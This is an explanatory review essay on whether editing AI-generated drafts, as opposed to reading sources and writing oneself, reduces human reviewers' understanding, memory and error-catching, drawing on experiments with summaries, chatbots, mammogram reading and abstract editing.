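# Does editing AI drafts leave human reviewers with a worse understanding than reading the sources?

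## What a reviewer can learn from a source and from a draft

When people review AI drafts, an AI system writes the first version of a text and a person corrects and approves it. Doctors now do this with clinic notes and replies to patients, radiologists with reports on scans, and researchers with data taken from medical trials. The *source* is the primary material the text is about, such as an interview transcript, a medical image or a trial report. The *draft* is the text the AI system generates from the source, and the *reviewer* is the person who corrects the draft and answers for the result. Before these tools existed, the same person usually read the source and wrote the text. The change may leave reviewers with a worse *understanding* of the source, meaning what they can recall, explain and judge about it without looking at the draft. This matters because many safeguards on AI rely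 on human oversight, in which a person is supposed to notice and correct the system's mistakes, and a reviewer who doesn't know the source has little basis for noticing them.

An official may need a one-page summary of a 40-page interview, a task the UK Home Office has faced with asylum claims. She can read the transcript and write the summary herself, or she can correct an AI draft with the transcript open in another window.

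### Writing a summary and correcting one

If the interviewee says on page 3 that he left home in March, and on page 31 that he left in May, the official writing about his departure has to connect the two passages, decide whether the conflict matters, and put it into words. Spirgel and Delaney (2014), in *Does Writing Summaries Improve Memory for Text?*, list the operations that advocates of summarising have in mind: choosing what to keep or delete, replacing particulars with a general term, and merging ideas from different places into new sentences.

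Correcting the draft is a different job. The official reads "he left in March", searches the transcript, finds March on page 3 and approves the sentence. She has checked it properly, but without seeing page 31. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), makes the same point about a historian who asks a language model for a draft before she has stated the problem in her own words. She then compares revisions with a finished text instead of constructing an account from the archive. Fourie adds that the draft acts as a default, because an author who makes no effort still has a plausible text instead of a blank page, and rejecting that text takes hard thinking.

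The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because most people summarise badly. Spirgel and Delaney cite research in which 82% of the sentences in people's summaries each came from a single sentence in the original, with the rest of the text deleted. A tired official can write a page this way without connecting any ideas. It is also possible for a conscientious reviewer to read all 40 pages before she opens the draft. The two tasks differ in what they require of someone who does the minimum.

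### The generation effect

Psychologists have studied one part of this difference since the 1970s. They call it the *generation effect*: people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave 24 students in Toronto a stack of 100 cards. One group saw a word, the first letter of a second word and a rule, and had to come up with the second word. For example, they had to produce "fast" from "rapid", "f" and the rule "synonym". The other group read both "rapid" and "fast" off the card. Everyone said both words aloud. Slamecka and Graf constrained the answers tightly because people who could generate anything they liked might pick words that are easy to remember anyway.

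The students who generated the words later recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. The advantage held when the same students did both tasks, when the experimenters gave no warning of a test, and in free recall, where people write down what they remember without prompts. In the last experiment, which used rhyming pairs and gave one word as a cue for the other, students recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read. One of the recognition experiments also tested memory for the cue word, which students had to read carefully to generate its partner, but generating improved memory only for the word they produced.

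Later research supports the generation effect. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) pooled 126 articles and estimated that people remember 58% of the items they generate and 48% of the items they read. In free recall, the figures are 36% and 27%. The gap shrinks to about 7 points when different people do the generating and the reading, which is the comparison closest to an office where some staff write and others edit. It widens to about 16 points when the test comes more than a day later, and disappears for meaningless strings of letters. However, the studies mostly used word lists, which are very different from a 40-page interview.

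In Spirgel and Delaney's first experiment, students read a 2,500-word psychology article and then either summarised it with the text in front of them, restudied it, or did a word puzzle. The summarisers correctly answered 64% of test questions on points they had included in their summaries and 16% on points they had left out. Some of that gap probably reflects selection, since people write down what already struck them. The summaries contained only a quarter of the important points. Across five experiments, students who wrote summaries did no better than those who restudied the text.

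So an official who edits a draft, but spends the time she saved rereading the transcript, might remember as much as one who writes her own. But remembering is only part of understanding. *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text* (Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, 2023) pooled studies of outlines. An instructor's outline is a fair stand-in for a draft because someone else has already selected what to include. These outlines helped memory as much as outlines that learners made themselves, but improved comprehension only about half as much.

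People can also learn from writing how much they have missed. In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (2003), students who wrote summaries some time after reading were far better at predicting their own test scores than students who wrote none. Students who wrote immediately after reading were not. A reviewer who overestimates how well she understands an interview sees no reason to go back to it.

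### Two ways to trust a draft too much, and two kinds of error

A draft can influence judgement as well as memory. *Anchoring* means staying too close to a starting point, here the content and wording of the draft. The official is anchoring if she keeps the draft's order and emphasis because they were there first. Fourie cites an experiment in which engineers reproduced the flaws of an example design even after explicit warnings about them. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The official shows this bias if she has seen "May" on page 31 and still leaves "March" in the draft because the system wrote it.

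*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The results therefore show that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how large the effect would be in a clinic.

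The errors also come in two kinds. A *false statement* is something in the draft that the source does not support, and an *omission* is something important in the source that the draft leaves out. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to them. If the draft has 20 sentences, the official can check them all with 20 searches of the transcript. To find what is missing, she has to read the transcript's 40 pages and know the case well enough to recognize that a passage should have been included.

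People are poor at noticing what is missing, even when the subject is familiar. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with some of the main branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put more weight on the branch for "all other problems", but both students and experienced garage mechanics put hardly any more weight on it. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

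Something similar happens with images. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts but 39% with them, even though they could see the whole image both times. The sample was small and the cases were deliberately rich in errors, but the drop is large. Readers who have only a summary are in an even worse position. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, describes work by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that this was because the summary left out details.

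### Four outcomes and some arithmetic

Disputes about AI drafting often run together four outcomes:

- the quality of the final text, which a colleague can judge by reading it against the source;
- the errors caught, which researchers can count if they know what was wrong with the draft;
- the reviewer's understanding of the source, which takes a test with the draft out of sight;
- later unaided skill, meaning how well the reviewer does the job on a new source without the tool.

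An employer normally sees only the finished text. Fourie argues that a manuscript shows nothing of what its author has learned, so the text can improve while the author's judgement gets worse.

A simple formula shows how the first three come apart:

*escaped errors = errors in the draft × share the reviewer misses*

An escaped error is one that is still in the text after review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official's own first version of the summary has ten errors and she misses 60% of them on rereading, so six escape. The AI draft has five errors: two false statements and three omissions. She catches one of the false statements and none of the omissions, so she misses 80%, and four errors escape. The edited AI draft is better than the summary she would have written. But when a colleague asks her 20 questions about the interview the next day, she answers 9 from memory, whereas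 she would have answered 14 if she had written the summary herself.

Her checking got worse and the text got better, because the draft started with fewer errors. That advantage depends on the draft staying good. If an unusual interview produces a draft with eight errors and she still misses 80%, then 6.4 escape on average, which is worse than writing by hand. The break-even point is 7.5 errors. She cannot easily tell from the page which sort of draft she has, least of all when the extra errors are omissions. (The formula also treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that the reviewer adds none of her own.)

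Averages can hide the same trade-off. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 yes-or-no judgements. On her own, she gets 80% right, both in the 80 cases where the AI is right and in the 20 where it is wrong. When she sees the AI's answers, she gets 90% right in the first group and 40% in the second, so her overall accuracy is still 80%.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
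| AI wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 8 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 80 |

An evaluation that reports only the bottom row would show no effect, even though the reviewer now catches half as many of the AI's 20 mistakes, which are the cases she is there to catch. *Automation*, an experiment on decision aids, found a similar pattern. Participants with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly, but having it caused them to miss events that it failed to point out.

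The total number of correct decisions can rise while the outcome people care about most gets worse. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. AI support raised the number of correct decisions from 562 (74%) to 610 (80%), entirely because there were fewer false alarms. But the number of cancers detected fell from 307 to 284. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net drop of 23 detected.

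### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign experts to three groups, all working on material from their own field. One group would read the source and write the text, another would edit an AI draft with the source at hand, and the third would edit the draft without the source. Comparing the first two groups would show what people lose by editing a draft instead of writing the text, and comparing the last two would show how much access to the source helps. The researchers would plant omissions and false statements in the drafts and count how many of each kind the editors miss.

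Then they would take everything away and test the participants on the source, immediately and again some weeks later. The test would need free recall, questions on points that were in the draft and points that were not, and a judgement that depends on the whole source, such as whether a new document contradicts the interview. The delay is essential because the generation effect grows over time. They would also need to record how long each person spends with the source, because editing is usually quicker than writing and a difference in memory might come from reading time alone. Effects on skill would take longer to study, since one afternoon of editing is unlikely to dull anyone's ability. The groups would have to work in their assigned way for months before doing a new case without AI.

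Most existing studies measure only part of this. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), participants revised ten AI summaries to suit a particular audience. The original articles were on the screen, but participants didn't need them for the task, so the results can show how people edit but reveal little about what they know. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) brought participants back after a week, but to ask which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI and which without. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) tested comprehension, comparing note-taking methods that left more or less of the work to an AI. Readers who did more of the work themselves scored no higher, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. This is evidence against a large, general loss of comprehension from letting a machine do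 the writing, although these participants were taking notes on a document they were reading and had no faulty draft to correct.

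## Experiments on what people remember when an AI reads the documents first

The readers who tried AI margin notes read one short article and had no decision to make. An official with a case file has several documents, which may contradict each other and may not be equally trustworthy. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave people a small file of this kind and a decision to make. They varied when a chatbot was available, then took the file away and tested what people remembered of it.

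### Seven documents and a chatbot

Zhi and colleagues recruited 393 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a city councillor in an invented town where a company has contaminated the water. The company offers to deal with the pollution if the city drops its lawsuits and gives up future claims. Participants had to write an essay for the council explaining whether they would accept, using only seven documents:

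- a map of the contaminated areas;
- a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs;
- a newspaper report of a stormy town meeting;
- a pamphlet from a campaign group that opposes the offer;
- a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity;
- a trade union resolution that supports the offer;
- an interview with the company's founder on his ninetieth birthday, which has no bearing on the decision.

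Participants had either 10 minutes, which was tight, or 30, which was ample; people in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had all seven documents loaded and linked its answers to them. Some participants could use it for the first third of their time, some for the last third, some throughout and some never. Each of the eight combinations of time limit and chatbot access had 39 to 52 randomly assigned participants.

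Everyone in the 30-minute groups had the same amount of time, so a gap in memory could not come simply from finishing sooner. They could, however, divide that time differently between the documents and the chatbot.

The essays earned one point for each valid argument on an existing list, each reference to a document and each explicit judgement about a document's trustworthiness. They lost one point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers regraded those of 100 participants as a check. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

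Participants then took three tests without the documents. In the first, a recall test, they wrote down the main idea of every document they could remember, with no prompts. They scored one point for each correct summary and half a point for a partly correct one. Next, they saw the seven titles and judged how relevant and trustworthy each document was, and whether it supported or opposed the offer. Finally, they marked eight factual statements, half of them false, as true or false. Answering "I don't know" earned no points in the last two tests.

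### What they remembered

The average scores are below. The one-sidedness score is the difference between the number of valid arguments for the offer and the number against it.

| | No chatbot | Late access | Early access | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 10 minutes (out of 7) | 2.11 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| Recall, 30 minutes (out of 7) | 2.99 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 2.03 |
| Trustworthiness judged correctly, 30 minutes | 44.3% | 39.0% | 37.7% | 34.0% |
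| True-or-false statements, 30 minutes | 57.9% | 55.4% | 54.6% | 59.4% |
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 2.75 | 1.86 | 3.80 | 3.49 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 5.76 | 5.77 | 4.51 | 4.71 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 4.41 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.34 |

With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot remembered the main ideas of about three documents, and people who had it throughout remembered about two. This is the only difference in recall that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap so large. People with early or late access also remembered less than those without the chatbot, but the difference was significant only at the looser 10% level for early access and at neither level for late access.

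The estimates are rough. Judging by the published standard errors, the true gap between having the chatbot throughout and not having it could plausibly be from a third of a document to one and a half documents. Late access may not reduce recall at all, or may reduce it by a whole document, so the results don't establish that reading first and using the AI afterwards fully protects memory.

More time made little difference to recall among people who had the chatbot from the start. Those who had it for 30 minutes recalled about as much as those who had 10 minutes and no chatbot. Recall was 42% higher with 30 minutes than with 10 among people without the chatbot, and 32% higher among people with late access. Zhi and colleagues infer that early access can stop people absorbing the documents even when they have time to read them. This is plausible, but their test of whether extra time helped some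 groups more than others gave a clear result only for the essays. For recall, they report only the overall effects of time and of access.

People who had the chatbot throughout were also worse at judging which documents to trust, with 34.0% correct against 44.3% for people working alone. Reviewers need this judgement because a summary can repeat a campaign group's claim and a government agency's measurement in the same tone. But the measure is weak. Guessing among trustworthy, mixed and untrustworthy would score about 33%, so even the best group did poorly. The answer key is also debatable because it treats the union's resolution as trustworthy and the newspaper report as untrustworthy. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the effect was modest.

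The chatbot made no significant difference to scores on the true-or-false statements, but those scores are a poor measure of who understood more. No group averaged above 60%, and a participant who marked every statement "right" would have scored 50%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people with the chatbot learned the facts just as well and lost only the sense of which document said what.

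Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking also hardly varied with access to the chatbot, so the people who remembered least gave little sign of noticing that they remembered less.

### Why extra time helped some people more than others

The essays followed a different pattern from the memory tests. Under time pressure, people with early access to the chatbot wrote the best essays and people with late access wrote the worst. With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays than those who started with the chatbot, whether or not they got it at the end.

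Some individual comparisons are weaker than this description suggests. With 10 minutes, people with early access did significantly better than people with late access, but not significantly better than people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score. The evidence is solid that the effect of extra time depended on chatbot access. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised scores by 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for people with no chatbot, but only 1.2 for people with the chatbot throughout and 0.7 for people with early access.

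In the 30-minute groups, people with early access and people with late access both had ten minutes with the chatbot and twenty without it, so only the order differed. Those with early access gained little from their twenty minutes alone.

One possible reason, based on the activity logs, is that people who had the chatbot from the start added few arguments of their own when given more time. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies to that participant. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people working alone produced 2.1 more of these arguments and people with late access produced 1.8 more, compared with 0.28 more for early access and 0.07 more for access throughout. In 30 minutes, the chatbot gave people with access throughout an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4 in total.

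This count is somewhat unfair to heavy users of the chatbot. Someone who has already seen seven arguments from the chatbot has fewer left to find on a finite list, and an argument she worked out herself doesn't count as hers if the chatbot also mentioned it. The record of which documents people opened avoids this problem. While writing, people who had worked alone for 30 minutes went back to an average of 3.6 different documents, compared with 2.4 for people who had the chatbot throughout.

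Only 12% of the people who had the AI for the full 30 minutes copied any of its text, although 85% wrote sentences that overlapped with its wording. They most often reported using it to verify or clarify something, and next most often to summarise documents. Most guidance on AI would encourage these uses. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even these uses anchored people by steering which documents and ideas they pursued afterwards. People may also have had less reason to open a document once they thought they knew what it said, and either effect would mean less time spent with the source.

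Students sometimes do the same over a whole term. In Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*, a researcher named Fu describes an eight-week course in which students treated AI summaries as the main text and read the assigned texts only selectively, even though the course was about AI and had taught them better ways to use it.

### What late access added

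The chatbot did help people who had already made up their minds. After 30 minutes, people working alone had written about five valid arguments, nearly all for one side (the gap between the two sides was 4.4). People who got the chatbot late wrote just as many, but their arguments were significantly less one-sided, with a gap of 3.4.

Zhi and colleagues compared the final version of each late-access essay with the draft as it stood just before the chatbot became available. Of the 48 people in the 30-minute group, 15 made their essays less one-sided after the chatbot became available. Eight of them had given only arguments against the offer and then added an average of 2.2 in favour, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. One participant had read the documents, decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The participant then added that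 accepting would bring immediate financial relief and end the litigation.

People who had the chatbot throughout also had a smaller gap than people working alone. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot group writing fewer arguments, which would shrink the gap even if the balance stayed the same. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because dividing the average gap by the average number of arguments gives 86% for people working alone, 76% for those with access throughout and 65% for those with late access. The chatbot may therefore have improved the balance somewhat whenever people used it, and late access did so without reducing the number of arguments.

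Experiments on other tasks also favour starting without AI. Zhi and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that AI explanations of maths problems helped students most when they had tried the problems first. They also cite Qin and colleagues, who found that people doing creative writing had more original ideas when they had AI help only in the second half of the session than when they had it throughout.

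These results give some support to source-first review, in which the reviewer reads the source and records a judgement before seeing the draft, provided the reviewer has enough time. With 10 minutes, late access to the chatbot produced the lowest essay scores of all, and the most common approach in that group was to use it little or not at all. An office that adopts source-first review without allowing time for the reading might get the drawbacks without the benefit.

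### Reading a summary in place of the text

In the water experiment, the documents were always one click away. In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when readers don't have that access. This is the experiment on skilled readers and AI summaries mentioned earlier, and its details affect how far its main result can be trusted.

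The participants were 195 people aged 18 to 22, also from Prolific. In one session, each worked through five passages from the ACT, an American college entrance test, in random order and with a different condition for each passage. One passage came with no AI tool, and another was replaced by an AI summary. The other three came in full, one with an AI-generated outline that grouped the text under headings, one with a chatbot that answered questions, and one with a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage by asking questions. After each passage, participants answered the ACT's ten multiple-choice questions about it. They couldn't look back at the text, except for short excerpts where a question referred to particular lines.

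Etkin and colleagues then divided participants into stronger and weaker readers by their score on the passage without AI. Stronger readers averaged 82.5% on that passage and 66.5% when they read a summary. Weaker readers scored higher with a summary, averaging 55.4% compared with 44.9% without AI.

Both changes are probably exaggerated by regression to the mean. Suppose a reader who normally scores 70% gets 90% on the passage without AI because she happens to know the subject. She joins the stronger group, and on her next passage she will probably fall back towards 70% whatever tool she uses. Similarly, a reader who had bad luck on the passage without AI will tend to improve. This seems to have affected the results, since all four tools, including the three that left the whole passage on the screen, seemed to harm the stronger readers and help the weaker ones.

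Etkin and colleagues also divided the participants by their scores on college entrance tests taken years earlier, which luck on the day of the experiment could not affect. Stronger readers' scores fell from 76.5% to 67.6% with the summary. The effect size was 0.35, meaning that the average drop was about a third of the typical variation in that drop between people. No other tool significantly changed their scores. By this measure, weaker readers no longer appeared to benefit from summaries, and their scores fell slightly, but not significantly.

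Combining the published averages in proportion to the size of each group gives results for the whole sample, which avoid the problem altogether:

| What participants had | All readers | Stronger readers (by entrance test) |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage, no AI | 69% | 76.5% |
| AI summary only | 62% | 67.6% |
| Full passage as an AI outline | 68% | 73.0% |
| Full passage and question-answering chatbot | 68% | 74.4% |
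| Full passage and Socratic chatbot | 71% | 72.1% |

Comprehension fell most clearly with the tool that removed the source. When people still had the full passage, their comprehension was about the same on average as with no AI. This suggests that reviewers understand less when they approve drafts without opening the source, but probably lose little when they read it in full with an AI's help.

Etkin and colleagues suggest that lost detail hurts strong readers. If so, experts may have more to lose than beginners, since they get more from the source. The result may also depend on what the questions test. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which people recalled and learned more from summarised texts than from full ones. A short text can help people remember the main points, which is a reasonable goal for a student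 before an exam, but a reviewer often needs the detail that a summary would drop.

### Chatbots and web searches

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this subject, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic from either a language model or web links, then wrote advice for someone else.

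*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several such experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden and used either Google or ChatGPT to find out how. The groups read different material in different forms, so this experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two. The second experiment did so by giving 1,979 people the same information after a single query, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries, so that trust in one company over another could not explain the outcome.

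People who read the AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning less. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. It also contained fewer factual references, according to a press release reproduced in Price (2025), *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found advice from writers who had used AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to act on it.

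Melumad and Yun also gave people a chatbot that supplied live web links along with its answer, but the links didn't help. In Gizmodo's *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad reports that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to dig deeper. Reviewers using AI drafting tools that attach a citation to every sentence may likewise not follow the links unless the task requires it.

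None of this measures memory, however. Zhi and colleagues criticise Melumad and Yun for relying on participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and in the water experiment such ratings barely predicted performance. The advice is better evidence because other people could judge it, but thin advice can come from low effort as well as limited knowledge. Participants had less reason to try than a professional who has to sign the result because, as Hedrih points out, their pay did not depend on how good their advice was.

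An earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), similarly found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model made less mental effort but reached less depth than students who used a search engine. Using a search engine is only a rough substitute for reading a source, though, since people may skim a few pages and close the rest.

AI summaries can shift opinions even when the other material stays on the page. Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This shift was small, but the summary was a single paragraph that participants had not been asked to read or correct. Summaries stressing harms had more effect at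 the top of the page than in the middle.

### Notes beside a text

The experiments on AI margin notes remain the main contrary evidence. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel report three experiments, all using non-fiction texts of about 500 words. Two hours after reading, participants had 60 seconds to answer six questions on each text without looking at it.

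In the first experiment, 26 people asked an AI questions either in a separate chat panel or in comments attached to particular passages. In the second, 30 people received three AI summaries of passages that either they or the AI had chosen. Letting the AI choose saved 39 seconds, but people rated their ownership of the notes at about 7 out of 100, compared with 50 when they chose the passages themselves. The AI also tended to choose passages near the beginning of the text, while people chose from throughout. The third experiment compared six kinds of note, ranging from those written entirely by the AI to those the reader wrote without it. None of the three experiments found a significant difference in comprehension.

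The first two experiments had 26 or 30 people and six questions per text, so only a large difference would have been visible. The setting also made a loss of understanding unlikely. The texts suited 13- or 14-year-olds, took a few minutes to read and stayed on the screen, so most participants could read every word whatever the AI did. One participant said that generating all the summaries at once would encourage people not to read the document. The temptation to skip reading would be much stronger with a 40-page transcript.

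Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) did find a difference after a longer delay. In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, they tested secondary-school pupils three days after the pupils had studied texts in different ways. Joshi and Vogel report that pupils did better when they took notes, with or without a chatbot, than when they only asked the chatbot questions about the text. Pupils preferred using the chatbot on its own because it was more enjoyable and less work. It seems that using an AI need not harm memory if people still do some of the selecting and writing themselves, although the experiment did not directly compare note-taking with and without the chatbot.

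Across these experiments, the losses tend to appear when people read the AI's text instead of the sources. Etkin and colleagues removed the passage. In the water experiment, people could open all seven documents, but those with the chatbot opened fewer while they wrote. Readers with margin notes had little to gain by skipping anything, and their scores did not measurably fall.

### From chatbots to drafts

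Nobody in these experiments corrected an AI draft. Participants in the water experiment wrote their own essays even when they had the chatbot throughout, so they still had to choose arguments and put them into words. An official who receives a finished summary does less of that work, and research on the generation effect suggests she would remember less. But her job is to check the draft, so she has to go back to the source, though mainly to the passages the draft covers. Asking a chatbot for a summary does not require this.

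The participants were also mostly members of the public or students, working for less than an hour on material that was new to them. Zhi and colleagues chose a task that needed no special knowledge, and they warn that their results may not carry over to fields where expertise matters. Specialists know what to look for and may notice from a summary alone that something is missing. They also tend to work under time pressure. When people had only 10 minutes, the chatbot made no significant difference to recall, because nobody remembered much. A caseworker who used to skim the file may therefore lose little recall by using the tool, and may write a better decision with it.

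Most of the studies tested people within minutes or hours of the task. Because the generation effect grows with time, these tests may understate the difference between writing and editing. Kreijkes and colleagues waited three days, but their participants were schoolchildren preparing for a test. Professionals may have to defend a decision months later, when the file is closed and they have only their own summary to remind them.

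The AI output in the two main experiments was also unusually reliable. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their pilots in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, and Etkin and colleagues saw no invented content when they reviewed their tools' output. People who trusted the AI were therefore not misled by false statements, but they did miss whatever it left out. To measure what happens when a draft is wrong, an experiment needs drafts with known kinds of errors and people whose task is to find them.

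## How much of an AI draft survives human editing

Studies of editing usually count the changes between the draft and the finished text. They seldom test what the editor knows about the source, and the number of changes is weak evidence of that. One official could read an entire 40-page transcript, find the draft summary accurate, and approve it unchanged, while another could rewrite every sentence in her own style without opening the transcript. The number of changes is better evidence of how strongly a draft influences the final text.

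### Translators and summarisers

Professional translators have been correcting machine output, a job they call post-editing, for longer than almost anyone else. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) cite research in which post-editing made translators more productive without lowering quality. They tested whether highlighting suspect words would help 42 professionals edit machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. They planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as a negated statement or a changed number. All three highlighting methods marked most of the planted errors, but none made the translators consistently faster. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for the editor and the passage, and only 41% when it didn't. How much a draft is edited therefore depends partly on the editor's habits.

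Knowing the material may also lead people to change more. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked 16 researchers in language technology and a second group of four translators and linguists to correct French machine translations of English research abstracts. They encouraged the researchers to work on their own papers. On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the machine translations averaged 175 words, the translators and linguists' versions 177, and the researchers' versions 196. Length is a crude measure of how much each group changed, and the extra words may not be improvements.

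Translators editing a draft also usually see the original beside it, matched sentence by sentence, so if the software drops a sentence, they see a gap. Summaries don't have this layout because they are meant to leave out most of the source.

In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) hired 72 people with experience in writing or journalism to summarise short news articles or Reddit posts. Some wrote from scratch, some edited a summary by an AI much weaker than today's, and some edited a summary by a person. Other people rated the results out of 7. For Reddit posts, the AI drafts scored 4.65, the edited versions 5.48 and the summaries from scratch 5.76, so editing closed about three-quarters of the gap. The difference between edited AI drafts and summaries from scratch was statistically significant for Reddit posts but not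 for news.

Experiments can also make editors look more diligent than they are by excluding people who don't edit. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, 46 people finished the task in a plausible amount of time, and 16 of them left the first AI summary unchanged. The researchers excluded those 16 because they took the lack of edits as a sign that the participants weren't trying. That may be right, but the reviewers in an office include people who approve drafts unchanged.

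### Scientific abstracts, with money at stake

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave people a financial reason to edit well. They chose 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from excerpts of the paper. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to act as authors, and analysed the work of 297, 80% of them students. Each participant edited three abstracts with the excerpts alongside. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit either the published human abstracts or the AI ones, and randomly chose whether to tell them which kind they had.

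Authors earned $15 for taking part. The computer picked one of their three abstracts, and they earned another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. Reviewers scored the edited abstract against the published one from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good and anything higher counted as acceptance. They didn't know where the edited abstract had come from, and they earned a bonus if their score was close to two other reviewers' scores.

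Hazra and colleagues measured editing as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the edited one.

| Abstract | Average characters changed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human, origin not stated | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, origin stated | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, origin not stated | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, origin stated | 211 | 77.3% |

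When authors didn't know whether an abstract was written by AI or a human, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones (β = −64.9, p = 0.038). The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because each author edited three abstracts and one person's edits tend to be alike. When authors knew who or what had written the abstract, the gap shrank to 37 characters and was no longer statistically significant.

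The average also combines two opposite results. Authors with undergraduate or master's degrees changed the unlabelled AI abstracts less than the human-written ones, while those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, whereas less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality.

Authors were also more confident in their edits to unlabelled AI abstracts, by 2.34 points on a slider from 0 to 50 (p = 0.011). They had rated these abstracts as more readable than the human ones (73 vs 68 out of 100). When the analysis adjusted for readability, the difference in confidence fell to 1.25 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.123). More readable prose seems to have made them more confident, regardless of who wrote it.

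The confidence scores may not reflect how confident authors really were. Authors earned one cent for every point on the slider if reviewers accepted the abstract and lost nothing if they didn't, so someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would always have chosen 50. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design these questions to draw out accurate beliefs.

Lighter editing did not significantly reduce the chance of acceptance. However, the test differed slightly between the two kinds of abstract. An unedited published abstract would be compared with itself, so it should score 50 and fail, whereas an unedited AI abstract could win.

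### What the editors changed

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's logs of every keystroke to study how people edited. It excluded 22 sessions in which authors appeared to have used AI, leaving 869, and divided the edits into bursts separated by a pause of more than two seconds or a jump to another part of the text. About 30% of bursts mainly replaced words or phrases, 28% added material, 23% cut it, and 19% restructured a sentence or more.

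Knowing the source of an abstract changed how people with at least a master's degree edited it. When they knew an AI had written it, the share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and the share of substitution rose by 19. When they knew a person had written it, restructuring rose by 11 points and substitution fell by 18. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. People may also see less point in reworking an argument that no person made, although the logs don't record motives.

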